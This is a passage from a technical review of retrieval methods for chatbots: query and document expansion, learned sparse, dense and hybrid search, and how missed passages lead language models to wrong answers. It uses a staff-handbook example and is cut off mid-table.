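The last row matters because repeating the question is common. Li and colleagues put five copies of it before the generated text, as do Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* The copies keep a long pseudo-document from outweighing the question. Here they also keep weight on "PTO", the word that caused the problem, and B ranks above A again. A longer pseudo-document would shift the ranking back towards A. The copies have no effect in software that counts repeated words only once.

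**A hypothetical document** is also a generated passage, but it is meant for dense retrieval. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022) introduced this method, HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*. A model writes a passage, and the software looks for the real passages whose embeddings are closest to it. According to *Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024), the system can average the embeddings of several generated passages, and the search then compares documents with documents, which is easier than comparing a short question with a long text. Gao and colleagues accept that the generated passage may contain false details and rely on the embedding to remove most of them. It therefore helps here if the embedding barely distinguishes "accrue" from "do not accrue".

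In Yoon and colleagues' formula, the average also includes the question's embedding. With one generated passage, the question makes up half of the average. Its share shrinks as more passages are added, so it does less to offset an error that they all repeat.

In all three forms, the software should use the generated text only for searching. If it also passed the sentence above to the model that writes the answer, that model might repeat it.

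### When the model does not know the answer

In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) tested whether expansion still works when the model does not know the subject. They had the model answer each question without search and separated the questions it could answer from those it could not. Then they had the same model expand every question and compared the gains in the two groups.

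One of their collections was MS MARCO, which consists of real web searches. For this collection, GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each answer was at least partly correct. The table gives the change in BM25's scores, in points out of 100, when GPT-3.5 wrote the expansions.

| What the model wrote | Recall@100, answer known | Recall@100, not known | nDCG@10, answer known | nDCG@10, not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
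| Keywords | +4.84 | −1.05 | +2.59 | −0.87 |
| Pseudo-document | +9.72 | +1.91 | +5.20 | −0.55 |
| Reworded question | +4.31 | +2.50 | +1.81 | +0.07 |

Without expansion, BM25's recall@100 was almost the same for both groups, 65.9 and 65.4, so the unfamiliar questions were not simply harder to search for. The pseudo-document worked best for questions the model could answer. Rewording the question was safer for the others, probably because paraphrasing takes less knowledge than answering.

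Abe and colleagues attributed the damage from expansion to wrong names. A model's pseudo-answer to a "what" or "who" question tends to include proper nouns, which retrieval systems weight heavily, so a wrong name leads them to retrieve the wrong passages. In a test with another model, Llama 3 8B, expansion did not help with "what" and "who" questions that the model could not answer, but it still helped with "how" questions, whose answers seldom depend on names.

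The pattern did not hold everywhere. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, BM25 gained about as much from pseudo-documents whether or not the model knew the answer. Dense retrieval got worse in both cases, losing 10.0 points of nDCG@10 when the model did not know the answer and 1.9 when it did.

Ambiguous questions caused a different problem, a large loss of recall. Abe and colleagues used older TREC web searches and counted a search as highly ambiguous if it had four or more subtopics. Keywords from Llama 3 8B cut BM25's recall@100 on these searches by 17.39 points, from 58.78 to 41.39, compared with a loss of 4.60 points on less ambiguous searches. Yet nDCG@10 on the highly ambiguous searches rose by 11.31 points. A likely reason is that the extra words favoured one meaning, which filled the top ten with good results for that meaning and pushed out results for the others. The evaluation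 ignored results that no assessor had judged, which can inflate a new method's scores, so the true rise may be smaller.

BM25 lost far more on this collection than on their other two ambiguous ones. On questions about names that several things share, keywords changed recall@100 by less than a point. Expansion generally helped on these questions, or at least did no harm, when the user meant the most popular thing with that name, as measured by Wikipedia page views. It helped less when the user meant a less popular one.

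Abe and colleagues did not test private acronyms, so applying their results to a company's own vocabulary is an inference. Questions containing a term such as "FZ", which one sales team uses for a record of a new business opportunity, should fare like the questions the model could not answer, or worse. A model asked to expand "How do I create an FZ?" might write about free zones, where goods are exempt from customs duty, and the search would then favour passages on shipping. The search would still find the passages that use "FZ" as long as the software keeps the original question and gives it enough weight. HyDE with many generated passages would be riskier, because the question would be only a small part of the average. With "PIP", the model would probably choose the most common meaning on the web, whatever the company means by it.

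The models of late 2026 contain far more knowledge than the older GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, so many public questions should move from the "not known" group to the "known" one. A newer model still needs the developer to put the glossary entry for "FZ" into the prompt, because that term is defined only in the company's own records.

### Answers the model has memorised

The benchmarks for these methods mostly use public text, such as Wikipedia and published papers, that was probably in the language models' training data. So a pseudo-document might work because the model is reproducing the passage the search is supposed to find.

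Yoon and colleagues looked for signs of this on three fact-checking benchmarks, where the task is to retrieve evidence for or against a claim. Seven language models wrote passages about each claim, using both Query2doc and HyDE. GPT-4o-mini then checked whether any generated sentence followed from the evidence that human annotators had marked as correct. The share of claims with such a sentence ranged from 27.6% to 83.5% across combinations of benchmark, model and method, and was above 40% in most of them.

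They then compared the claims with such a sentence ("matched") and those without one ("unmatched"). These are the results when GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages:

| Test | No expansion, all claims | Expansion, all claims | Expansion, matched | Expansion, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query2doc with BM25, Wikipedia claims, recall@5 | 31.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 | 23.8 |
| HyDE with dense retrieval, scientific claims, recall@5 | 55.1 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 50.8 |

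The expanded search did worse on the unmatched claims than the ordinary search did on all claims. Yoon and colleagues conclude that memorised knowledge may have inflated the reported gains, but they do not claim to have shown that it caused them.

They do not report how the ordinary search did on the unmatched claims alone. Those claims may be more obscure and so harder to find evidence for by any method, in which case expansion might have helped them too. Abe and colleagues do report separate baselines, and they also found smaller gains where the model lacked the knowledge. A model that has partly memorized a medical textbook is useful for a chatbot that searches it, but published benchmarks probably overstate the gains for a chatbot that searches a staff handbook.

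### Weak and strong retrievers

In 2023, Weller and colleagues tested eleven techniques for expanding queries or documents on twelve datasets and up to 24 retrieval models. Models that did better without expansion gained less from it, and the best ones mostly got worse. On one set of web searches, HyDE's generated passages raised the nDCG@10 of DPR, an early dense retriever, from 38.4 to 57.2, but lowered that of a large reranker from 71.7 to 67.7. With another technique, BM25's score fell 4.0 points on web searches and rose 4.5 points on financial questions.

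To find out why, they examined 30 cases where expansion had made the results worse. Two involved relevant documents that nobody had labelled. In the other 28, the added text had diluted the question or made an irrelevant document look relevant. For example, a question about using bitcoin as collateral gained the phrase "Home Equity Line of Credit", and a document about such loans moved ahead of the right one. The main exception was very long questions, where expansion often helped because the model tended to shorten them.

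Barron and colleagues disputed this in September 2026, at least for one kind of strong retriever. They tested SPLADE-v3, a word-based search in which a neural model already adds related words to both questions and documents. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote four kinds of query expansion for three scientific collections: a list of terms, a pseudo-document, four short reference passages, and text based on an initial search. Every kind raised average nDCG@10 on every collection, and eleven of the twelve gains were statistically significant. The best method improved the score by 4.8% on NFCorpus, 8.9% on TREC-COVID and 9.5% on SciDocs.

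They also varied the original question's weight in the combined query. All 90 settings with a weight of at least 30% beat SPLADE-v3 alone, and every failure came at 10% or 20%. Shuffling the generated words kept the gains, so the gains came mostly from the vocabulary rather than the sentences.

The two studies can be partly reconciled. Weller and colleagues only reranked the top 100 passages from BM25, so expansion could harm the ranking but not add passages that BM25 had missed. Barron and colleagues searched whole collections, and the best method on each raised recall@100 by 6% to 10%. Weller and colleagues also joined the new text to the question and let the model weight it, whereas Barron and colleagues fixed its weight. In one of Weller and colleagues' tests on web searches, replacing the question with the new text lowered the large reranker's score by 7.9 points, while appending the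 text lowered it by 3.5. This fits the finding that the original question needs to keep its weight.

The question remains open, because an earlier SPLADE model lost 4.3 points on Weller and colleagues' web searches and gained 1.3 on the financial ones, and neither study ran the weighted mixture on web searches. Scientific collections suit expansion because their users type a few plain words and the papers use technical ones. Barron and colleagues add that their language model may have been trained on the benchmarks.

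The contrast suggests using the expanded query for the first search, where a missing word can keep a passage off the list, and the user's original question for reranking, where extra words are mostly noise. In the handbook example, expansion would get passage A onto the list, and the reranker would then have to recognise it as the answer to "Do I still earn PTO while on FMLA?"

### Grounding the expansion in the collection

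One way to stop a language model from guessing is to show it text from the collection. Barron and colleagues tested four methods, and the one that did this was the best on NFCorpus and SciDocs but the worst on TREC-COVID. Like ordinary feedback, it takes its text from a first search, which may return irrelevant passages.

Li and colleagues built examples from the collection in advance by running practice questions through BM25 and having a reranker choose the best passage for each. They put four of these question-passage pairs into the prompt so that the model could imitate the style of the collection's passages. Two models then each wrote an expansion, and a third pass merged them. On 54 web searches, BM25's nDCG@10 was 58.7 with one model's expansion and 62.9 with the merged version. Letting one model write up to 128 tokens instead of 64 lowered the score to 54.3.

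Le, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026), in *EviQE*, worked on the choice of passages that the model reads. EviQE works as follows:

1. Ten different methods, including Query2doc, each rewrite or expand the question.
2. BM25 searches with the original question and each of the ten versions, and keeps the top ten passages from each search.
3. A language model grades every passage in the combined pool against the original question.
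4. Another model reads the best ten and writes one expansion.
5. BM25 searches with the question and that expansion.

The ten methods found different passages. On a 2019 set of web searches, the best single method found 17% of the relevant passages, while their pooled results contained 33%. EviQE raised average nDCG@10 by 4.8% on three sets of web searches and by 3.2% on five other collections, compared with a method that repeatedly searches and rewrites. Most of the gain disappeared when the grading model chose only from BM25's top 100 results for the original question, so the variety of searches mattered as well as the grading. Second and third rounds of expansion lowered the score.

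The gain depended on which model wrote the expansion. Le and colleagues mostly used a small one, Qwen2.5-7B. With the much larger DeepSeek-V3, EviQE scored 0.575 on the web searches, against 0.574 for the best single rewriting method. EviQE also needs eleven searches and up to about 40 gradings per question. A chatbot that has already graded the passages could answer directly from the highest-graded ones. If any one of the ten versions had included "family and medical leave", passage A would be in the pool.

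Developers often adapt a neural retriever to a new subject by having a language model write practice questions for each document. In *tRAG*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the model mostly reuses words from the document, so the retriever gets little practice with vocabulary mismatch. For passage A, a model would probably write "Do employees accrue annual leave during medical leave?", not a question about PTO. tRAG generates keywords from all the documents in the collection, filters them for relevance, and offers the model words that the document lacks. This raised the recall of such unseen terms in the practice questions by 10.6%. tRAG does not change what a user types. It could teach a retriever that "PTO" belongs with passage A only if other handbook passages use "PTO", as they do here.

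### Expansion for an index that only matches exactly

Query expansion matters most when the index cannot return partial matches. *InfiniSearch*, from November 2026, searches the enormous text collections used to train language models, with an index that finds exact strings of tokens. It misses any document that does not contain the search term, however relevant the document is.

The system has a language model pick out the key phrases in a question, suggest five alternatives for each, and add ten associated terms. For a question about vicarious trauma, the alternatives include "secondary traumatic stress" and "compassion fatigue". The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the terms and measured how many relevant documents contained at least one search term. They tested this on 301 questions that they had also used to develop the system.

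| Search terms | Average recall | Recall on the worst tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Key phrases only | 69.6% | 15.9% |
| With alternatives | 82.3% | 37.8% |
| With alternatives and associated terms | 85.0% | 45.4% |

The associated terms added little on average but helped the hardest questions. But the full set of terms matched 3.8 million documents per question, of which about 228 were relevant. InfiniSearch therefore mostly requires two terms to occur near each other and caps the number of matches, and smaller models then filter and rerank the remaining documents. Of the relevant documents that matched at least one term, 37.7% contained only one and so could not match a pair.

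After that filtering, recall@100 was 0.22, against 0.14 for BM25 with the same reranker. The first stage took a median of 32.7 seconds per question on a large web collection, excluding the time to generate the keywords, while BM25 took 0.39 seconds. InfiniSearch is built for collections far larger than that one, and a company with a few thousand documents would gain nothing from its index. Exact matching also misses any document that misspells the term, unless the document also uses one of the alternatives.

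## Dense, learned sparse and hybrid retrieval

Query expansion adds words to the question. Developers can instead enrich the index, so that passage A, the sentence about accruing annual leave on family and medical leave, can match "Do I still earn PTO while on FMLA?" even though the two share no useful words. The index can store extra text for each passage, weights for words that the passage only implies, or an embedding. All three find passages that BM25 misses. Embeddings also miss some that BM25 finds, so many systems run both searches and merge the results.

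### Extra text for each passage

In document expansion, a model writes extra text for every passage before the software indexes it. The best-known method, doc2query, has the model predict questions the passage could answer. For passage A it might predict "Does PTO build up during FMLA leave?", which gives BM25 both acronyms to match. If the model added the acronyms to every passage on those subjects, A would score about 8.0, as it did with a glossary, and would again rank above passage B, which is about booking days off. The model runs only at indexing, so the user doesn't wait for it.

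If the model mostly predicts words already in the document, as Lee and colleagues found with practice questions, the method would not help BM25 here.

*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) compared several search methods on 6,980 web questions from MS MARCO, with 8.84 million passages to search. It used MRR@10, the average across questions of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten. BM25 scored 0.183 on the original passages and 0.277 after docT5query, a 2019 version of doc2query, expanded them. BM25's recall@1000 rose from 0.853 to 0.947.

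In 2024, Anthropic described a related method called contextual retrieval. A language model reads the whole document along with one passage and writes a short note on where the passage fits, and the software puts the note in front of the passage before indexing it. This helps with acronyms that a document defines only once. The handbook's rule "Up to five days of PTO roll over into January" might get the note "From the section on paid time off (PTO)", and a question about carrying over paid time off would then match it.

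### Learned weights for words

SPLADE, which Thibault Formal and colleagues introduced in 2021, also adds words to passages, but it stores them as numbers. It uses a language model that can estimate, for each position in a text, how well every word in its vocabulary would fit there. Formal, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SPARSEUP*, give the formula that turns these estimates into weights:

> weight of word j = the largest value, over all positions i in the text, of ln(1 + max(0, Lᵢⱼ))

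Lᵢⱼ is the model's raw estimate for word j at position i. A negative estimate counts as zero, so most words get no weight. The logarithm keeps one very high estimate from dominating. Only a word's largest value across positions counts, so fitting at many positions does not increase its weight.

The software calculates weights for the question in the same way, multiplies the two weights of each word, and adds up the products. These invented weights show how passage A could score:

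| Vocabulary word | Weight in the question | Weight in passage A | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave | 1.39 | 1.95 | 2.70 |
| vacation | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.52 |
| accrue | 0.69 | 1.79 | 1.24 |
| Total | | | 5.46 |

The word "vacation" is in neither text. The model has inferred it from "PTO" in the question and from "annual leave" in the passage.

Because most weights are zero, this search can run on an inverted index like BM25's. In Formal and colleagues' model, an average MS MARCO question has nonzero weights for 40 words and an average passage has them for 180, from a vocabulary of about 34,000.

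Many vocabulary entries are fragments of words, and when the model has to split an unusual term into fragments, they tend to bring in irrelevant neighbours. In one reported example, the fragment "cle" activated "cre", "ce", "Cole" and "cane". An acronym such as "CACFP" would probably have the same problem. The model also merges capitalised and lower-case forms, which helps with "Paris" and "paris" but puts "IT" and "it" under one entry.

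### What an embedding learns

Developers train a dense retriever on questions paired with passages that answer them. Training moves each question's embedding closer to its answer's embedding and away from those of other passages. If enough of the training text uses "PTO" and "annual leave" in similar contexts, their embeddings end up close together, and passage A can rank first for the handbook question.

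Dense retrievers can still be sensitive to word choice. Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, replaced one to three words in each question with synonyms and searched the BRIGHT collections again. The nDCG@10 of ReasonIR, a retriever trained for questions that require reasoning, fell from 0.241 to 0.187. The score of GTE-Qwen2, a general-purpose model of similar size, rose slightly, from 0.233 to 0.245.

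Dense retrievers can also miss an answer written in everyday English. Park and colleagues studied one such retriever, SimLM. For the question "which pathogen depends on living cells", its first 1,000 results did not include the right passage, which explains that viruses need a living host. Instead, it gave a higher rank to a passage about how the body defends itself against pathogens. The researchers traced this to a part of the question's embedding that concerned the immune system, which the question does not mention.

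### The questions that BM25 fails

Park and colleagues also scored the methods on only the MS MARCO questions where BM25 missed the right passage. The passage was missing from BM25's top 10 for about 4,300 questions, from its top 100 for about 2,300 and from its top 1,000 for 988. The table gives MRR@10. "Concept search" is the researchers' own method, which breaks each embedding into a few dozen concepts and indexes them like words.

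| Method | All questions | BM25 misses top 10 | BM25 misses top 100 | BM25 misses top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with docT5query | 0.277 | 0.129 | 0.080 | 0.052 |
| SPLADE | 0.340 | 0.218 | 0.149 | 0.106 |
| Concept search | 0.368 | 0.248 | 0.185 | 0.143 |
| SimLM (dense) | 0.411 | not tested | not tested | 0.185 |

Every method still found some of the passages but lost much of its usual score. On the questions that BM25 missed in the top 100, SPLADE lost 56% and concept search lost 50%. On the hardest 988 questions, even the dense retriever lost 55%.

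Vocabulary mismatch accounts for only part of these losses. One question asks when a pregnant woman's "womb" rises above the pelvis, while the right passage uses "uterus". For another, "when does the fall start", BM25 matched the words but returned a passage about the speed of falling objects. Some questions are probably hard for any method. MS MARCO also marks only one passage as right for most questions, so some of BM25's apparent failures may be good passages that nobody had labelled.

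The comparison probably makes the newer methods look better than they would in a search of a company's staff handbook, because their developers trained them on MS MARCO's own training questions. Companies rarely have a similar set of questions for their handbooks.

### Rare names and unfamiliar terms

Dense retrievers can miss exact matches that BM25 finds. In 2021, Christopher Sciavolino and colleagues at Princeton showed that early dense retrievers did much worse than BM25 on simple questions about named people and places, such as where a little-known person was born. BM25 only has to match the name, while a dense retriever has to give it a useful embedding, which is difficult if the name was rare in its training text.

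The BEIR benchmark showed the same weakness with specialist vocabulary. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a review of search methods, early dense models beat BM25 on data like their training data but consistently lost to it on unfamiliar collections, including the biomedical questions of BioASQ. Dense models have since overtaken BM25 on average. The dense model in the comparison by Formal and colleagues has an nDCG@10 of 0.562 across 15 BEIR collections, while Lù's BM25 averaged about 0.40 on 15.

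Individual names can still cause failures. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes "blind spots", people, places and other entities that a dense retriever systematically fails to return. The paper's method predicts which entities are at risk from their embeddings alone, before anyone asks a question. It then expands the documents about those entities, using a knowledge base or text from a language model, which improved nDCG on three benchmarks for a range of retrievers.

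A private acronym such as the sales team's "FZ" is harder to handle because no public knowledge base explains it. A dense retriever has to embed the question using its other words, fragments of the acronym and whatever "FZ" means elsewhere, while BM25 only has to match the string. If the question describes the process without using the acronym, the dense retriever is more likely than BM25 to find the right passage, as long as the passage also describes the process.

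### The LIMIT test

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called LIMIT that looks trivially easy. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that one person likes, and each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes a particular thing. Exactly two documents answer each question, and all the answers come from the same 46 documents. The questions cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs of those documents.

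BM25 came close to a perfect score, while the best dense retrievers of the time struggled to reach 20% recall@100. The researchers then replaced the things in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score dropped by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for Qwen3 Embedding, a dense model, and BM25 ended up below most of the dense models.

The researchers explain the dense failures by the length of the embedding. They prove that if an embedding has d numbers, there are only so many different sets of k passages that it can put at the top:

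> d ≥ ln(number of possible sets of k passages) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

Here 2γ is the margin by which every right passage must outscore every wrong one. With a margin of 0.2, a search that could return any set of 100 passages from a million would need at least 425 numbers per embedding. Embeddings used in practice have up to about 4,000, so this limit is a concern for very large collections.

It doesn't explain the results on LIMIT, however. The formula requires only three numbers per embedding to retrieve two documents out of 46, and 12 were enough when the researchers adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the answers. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, offer a different explanation. They kept the document embeddings fixed and used each question's known answers to calculate the best possible embedding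 for it. These embeddings could reach at least 95% recall on nearly all of 20 collections, while real retrievers rarely passed 50%.

The models had failed to learn where to place new questions. Wikum and colleagues trained the large dense model Qwen3-Embedding-4B on 70% of the LIMIT questions. It learned those perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right documents for the rest, although it had seen all of those documents in training. On BRIGHT, the same model's recall was 98.2% on training questions and 24.5% on new ones. A company that trains a retriever on its own staff's questions should therefore test it on questions left out of training, because good results on the training questions are a poor guide to performance on new ones.

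In November 2026, Formal and colleagues compared models of similar size and training. Their table includes late interaction, which stores one embedding per token, finds the closest passage token for each question token, and adds up the similarities. The LIMIT scores are percentages.

| Model | LIMIT recall@2 | LIMIT recall@100 | nDCG@10, 15 BEIR collections | nDCG@10, medical questions | nDCG@10, financial questions |
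|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.562 | 0.565 | 0.598 |
| Learned sparse | 28.2 | 74.1 | 0.572 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Late interaction | 74.2 | 96.2 | 0.572 | 0.613 | 0.592 |

The averages on BEIR are almost equal, so a developer choosing by that benchmark would miss the difference on LIMIT. The sparse model is the researchers' own and had some extra training, and its earlier version scored only 8.1 on LIMIT. The sparse model also scored lower than the dense model on chemistry questions, 0.725 to 0.764.

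LIMIT is artificial, since few documents are lists of nearly 50 unrelated preferences. The closest equivalent among company documents is a long passage that covers many separate items, such as a table of error codes or a page of benefits. One embedding has to represent all the items, so the embedding of a question about a single item may not be close to it. Smaller passages would probably help.

### The missing patch notes

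The same problem can occur with real documents. Bacellar (2026), in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, studied questions about whether a software vendor has fixed a security flaw. The public notice of a flaw describes the attack and usually has a standard identifier, called a CVE number. The release note for the fix often contains little more than the announcement of a new version. A chatbot needs the release note to answer correctly, but the question is worded more like the notice.

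Bacellar collected 159 real notices and the matching release notes, and added 2,000 invented notices as distractors. None of the release notes contained the CVE number. The table shows how often each search method put the right release note in its top five.

| Question | BM25 | Dense (MiniLM, 22 million parameters) | Dense (E5-large, 335 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the product and the CVE number | 64.1% | 13.2% | 6.9% |
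| Describes the flaw in ordinary words | 13.8% | 27.0% | 25.2% |

When the question named the product, BM25 could match the name in the release note. The dense retrievers mostly returned notices, and the larger model did worse than the smaller one, perhaps because it was better at matching the question to notices that resembled it. When the question only described the flaw, all three searches missed most of the release notes.

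The results differed in two other fields. For 89.3% of questions about whether a US Supreme Court decision still stands, BM25 found the later decision that overruled it, because judges name the case they are overruling. Dense retrieval found the later decision for 17.2%. The questions about whether a drug is still approved described the illness without naming the drug, and BM25 found the recall notice for 0.4% of them, compared with 6.4% for dense retrieval.

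Bacellar searches for the notice first. BM25 put the right notice in its top five for 97.5% of the questions in ordinary words. The software then used the notice's CVE number to look up the release note, which also succeeded 97.5% of the time. This second step was almost certain to work because the test data recorded which release note belonged to which notice. BM25 also had an advantage because a language model had written the questions from the notices. But the method should also work for other documents with reliable links between them, such as a handbook rule and the memo that later changed it.

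### Merging two rankings

Hybrid retrieval usually runs BM25 and a dense search side by side. BM25's scores have no upper limit, while similarities between embeddings usually lie between −1 and 1, so adding them directly makes little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion, which Gordon Cormack and colleagues proposed in 2009, ignores the scores and uses only the ranks:

> fused score = the sum, over the lists that contain the passage, of 1 / (60 + rank)

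Suppose the dense search ranks passage A first for the handbook question and BM25 doesn't list it. Passage B, on booking days off, is first in BM25's list and twentieth in the dense list. Passage C, which says that PTO continues to build up during family and medical leave, also answers the question but mentions "PTO" only once.

| Passage | BM25 rank | Dense rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
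| B (booking days off) | 1 | 20 | 0.0289 |
| C (answers, mentions PTO) | 20 | 2 | 0.0286 |
| Any passage that is 61st in both lists | 61 | 61 | 0.0165 |
| A (answers, no shared word) | not listed | 1 | 0.0164 |

Fusion puts passage C in the top five, where BM25 alone would not have, but it helps A much less. The constant 60 keeps the difference in score between first and twentieth place small, so appearing on both lists matters far more than ranking first on one. If each list has 61 passages or fewer, every passage on both lists beats every passage on only one. BM25 lists 28 passages that contain "PTO" or "earn". If five of those are also on the dense list, A will not be among the five passages the model receives, even though dense search ranked it first.

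Giving the dense list more weight would lift A above B in this example only if that list counted more than 4.2 times as much as BM25's. Another common method rescales the scores in each list to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. A would then get 0.5, because it is first in one list and absent from the other, and B would get at least 0.5.

Abdallah and colleagues tested fusion with seven dense retrievers on BRIGHT. Averaging the rescaled scores helped the weaker retrievers and hurt the strongest:

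| Dense retriever | nDCG@10 alone | nDCG@10 averaged with BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| BGE | 0.137 | 0.172 |
| Instructor-L | 0.142 | 0.191 |
| SFR-Mistral | 0.183 | 0.231 |
| GTE-Qwen2 | 0.233 | 0.213 |
| ReasonIR | 0.241 | 0.212 |

Reciprocal rank fusion followed a similar pattern with smaller gains. The researchers recommend adding BM25 to dense retrievers that score below about 0.20 on BRIGHT and leaving it out for the best retrievers. That advice may not suit a company whose staff search for product codes, because BRIGHT's questions often share few keywords with their answers and BM25 scores only 0.145 on them.

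If the system has a reranker, the developer can avoid this problem by sending the reranker the top passages from both lists without fusing them first. Passage A would then reach the reranker because it leads the dense list. This fails when neither list contains the answer. Bacellar gave a reranker the top 20 passages from BM25 and the top 20 from a dense search. The reranker put the right release note in its top five for only 23.3% of the questions in ordinary words, because most of the right notes were in neither list.

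### Deciding which ranking to trust

Checking the index for a question's acronym can give a first indication of whether to trust BM25 or dense retrieval. If the question contains "FZ" and the index lists four passages with that string, BM25's results are fairly reliable. If it contains "FMLA" and the index has no such entry, BM25 has ranked the passages by the remaining words, and the dense list is probably better. *Embeddings vs. Grep*, the study of code search, found that classifiers and language models could not predict the better method from the query, but checking the index adds information that the query lacks.

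Retrieval scores are a poor guide to whether a search has succeeded. Abdallah and colleagues counted a search as successful if a right passage was in the top ten, and tested how well the top result's score predicted success. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful search has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. BM25 reached 0.60, and the 13 dense retrievers ranged from 0.53 to 0.59.

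The gap between the top result and the others may be more useful. *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026), which covers 11 retrievers and 28 datasets, reports that the right document tends to score well above the rest when a search succeeds, whereas a failed search produces similar scores. The handbook question fits this pattern, because every 15-word passage that mentions "PTO" twice gets exactly 5.35 from BM25. But a gap can also mislead. If only one passage contained "FMLA", such as the one about a notice in the staff break room, it would score 6.50, well above the others, without answering the question.

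A method that tries to use such differences automatically did badly in tests by Abdallah and colleagues. For each question, it gave more weight to the list whose top results stood out more clearly from the rest. This lowered ReasonIR's nDCG@10 from 0.241 to 0.146, while a plain average scored 0.212.

Disagreement between the two lists is another possible warning. O'Hare suggested it after his test with reworded questions, but neither he nor Abdallah and colleagues tried it. The software could count the passages that appear in both top tens and, when there are few, send more from each list to the reranker. For the handbook question, that would bring in passage A. A low count shows only that the lists differ, not which is better, and for a question about an "FZ" the dense list would be the worse one.

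Agreement between keyword and dense search also doesn't guarantee that they have found all the relevant passages. Killingback and Zamani (2025), in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks*, found that even the best models struggled when a question and its answer shared little wording or meaning, as when someone describes a half-remembered film. In Bacellar's test with questions in ordinary words, BM25 put the right security notice in its top five for 97.5% of questions and the small dense model did so for 93.7%. Both lists therefore contained the same notice for at least 91% of the questions, but most of the release notes that announced the fix were missing from both.

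## How a missed passage becomes a wrong answer

When a search misses the passage with the answer, the language model still has to write a reply, and it nearly always has other passages to work from. For "Do I still earn PTO while on FMLA?", keyword search finds 28 passages that contain "PTO" or "earn". It misses passage A, which says that staff on family and medical leave keep accruing annual leave. Suppose the five passages that reach the model include passage B, on booking days off, which ends "PTO taken without approval is unpaid." The model can then respond in three ways.

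| Response | What the employee might read | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | "The passages I found don't cover this. Please ask HR." | Honest, but no answer |
| Answers from memory | "Usually not. US law doesn't require employers to let you build up PTO on unpaid FMLA leave." | Right about the law, misleading about this company |
| Answers from a wrong passage | "No, that time is unpaid." | Wrong |

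The last reply misreads the end of passage B, which is about time off that a manager never approved. The employee may find this reply the hardest to doubt, because the chatbot can cite the handbook for it.

### When the passages do not contain the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if the passages support a plausible answer to the question. That answer doesn't have to be correct, so software can apply the test without knowing the correct answer. Without passage A, the context for the handbook question is insufficient, because passage B doesn't cover whether PTO builds up during leave.

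The researchers labelled 115 difficult questions by hand, each with its passages. For 52 of them the context was insufficient, though it was often closely related to the question. Five models from 2024 responded to those 52 as follows:

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
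| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |

Every model abstained at least half the time, but three of the five gave a wrong answer to more than a third of the questions. Each question accounts for about two percentage points here, so small differences between models mean little. The models also made errors on the 63 questions with sufficient context, where the share of wrong answers ranged from 3.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 25.4% for Gemma.

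Even when the context was insufficient, the best models of the time answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly on three larger benchmarks. Joren and colleagues give several reasons. The model may already know the answer, the passages may supply the one fact it lacked, or it may guess on a yes-or-no question. The answer to the handbook question is yes, so a chatbot that guessed "yes" would pass a test without having seen passage A, and the tester would not notice that the search had missed it.

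A chatbot that refused whenever the context was insufficient would lose these lucky or remembered correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when to answer. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10%. A strict refusal rule would probably lose fewer correct answers for a staff handbook than for general knowledge, since a model is unlikely to remember one company's leave rules.

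Error rates were much lower in a later experiment. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small open models five passages that the search had ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. The prompt told the models to abstain if the context lacked enough information, and they answered at most 1% of the questions.

The two experiments differ in several ways, so small models may not be more careful than large ones. Setiawan's prompt included an explicit rule about abstaining, and every reply had to begin with a decision to "answer" or "abstain". Joren and colleagues used a general prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Their passages were also more likely to prompt an answer, because the researchers had picked hard cases and added closely related text. Larger models have also learned more facts, which they can use when the passages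 fail. Without any passages, Setiawan's models correctly answered only 12% of the questions in the main comparison.

### When a passage seems to answer the question

Setiawan was mainly interested in passages that support a wrong answer. To create one, a program replaced the correct answer in a passage with another name, date or number of the same kind. For a question about who sang a certain song, it changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer" and left the rest of the passage unchanged. The model received the altered passage and four others that did not contain the answer, so the right response was to abstain.

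Given the same instruction to abstain, the models answered 41.6% of these questions on average. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct. The table compares this instruction with other approaches, using results averaged over three models and two sets of questions.

| Approach | Answered, evidence missing | Answered, one misleading passage | Answered, supporting passages only |
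|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about abstaining | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
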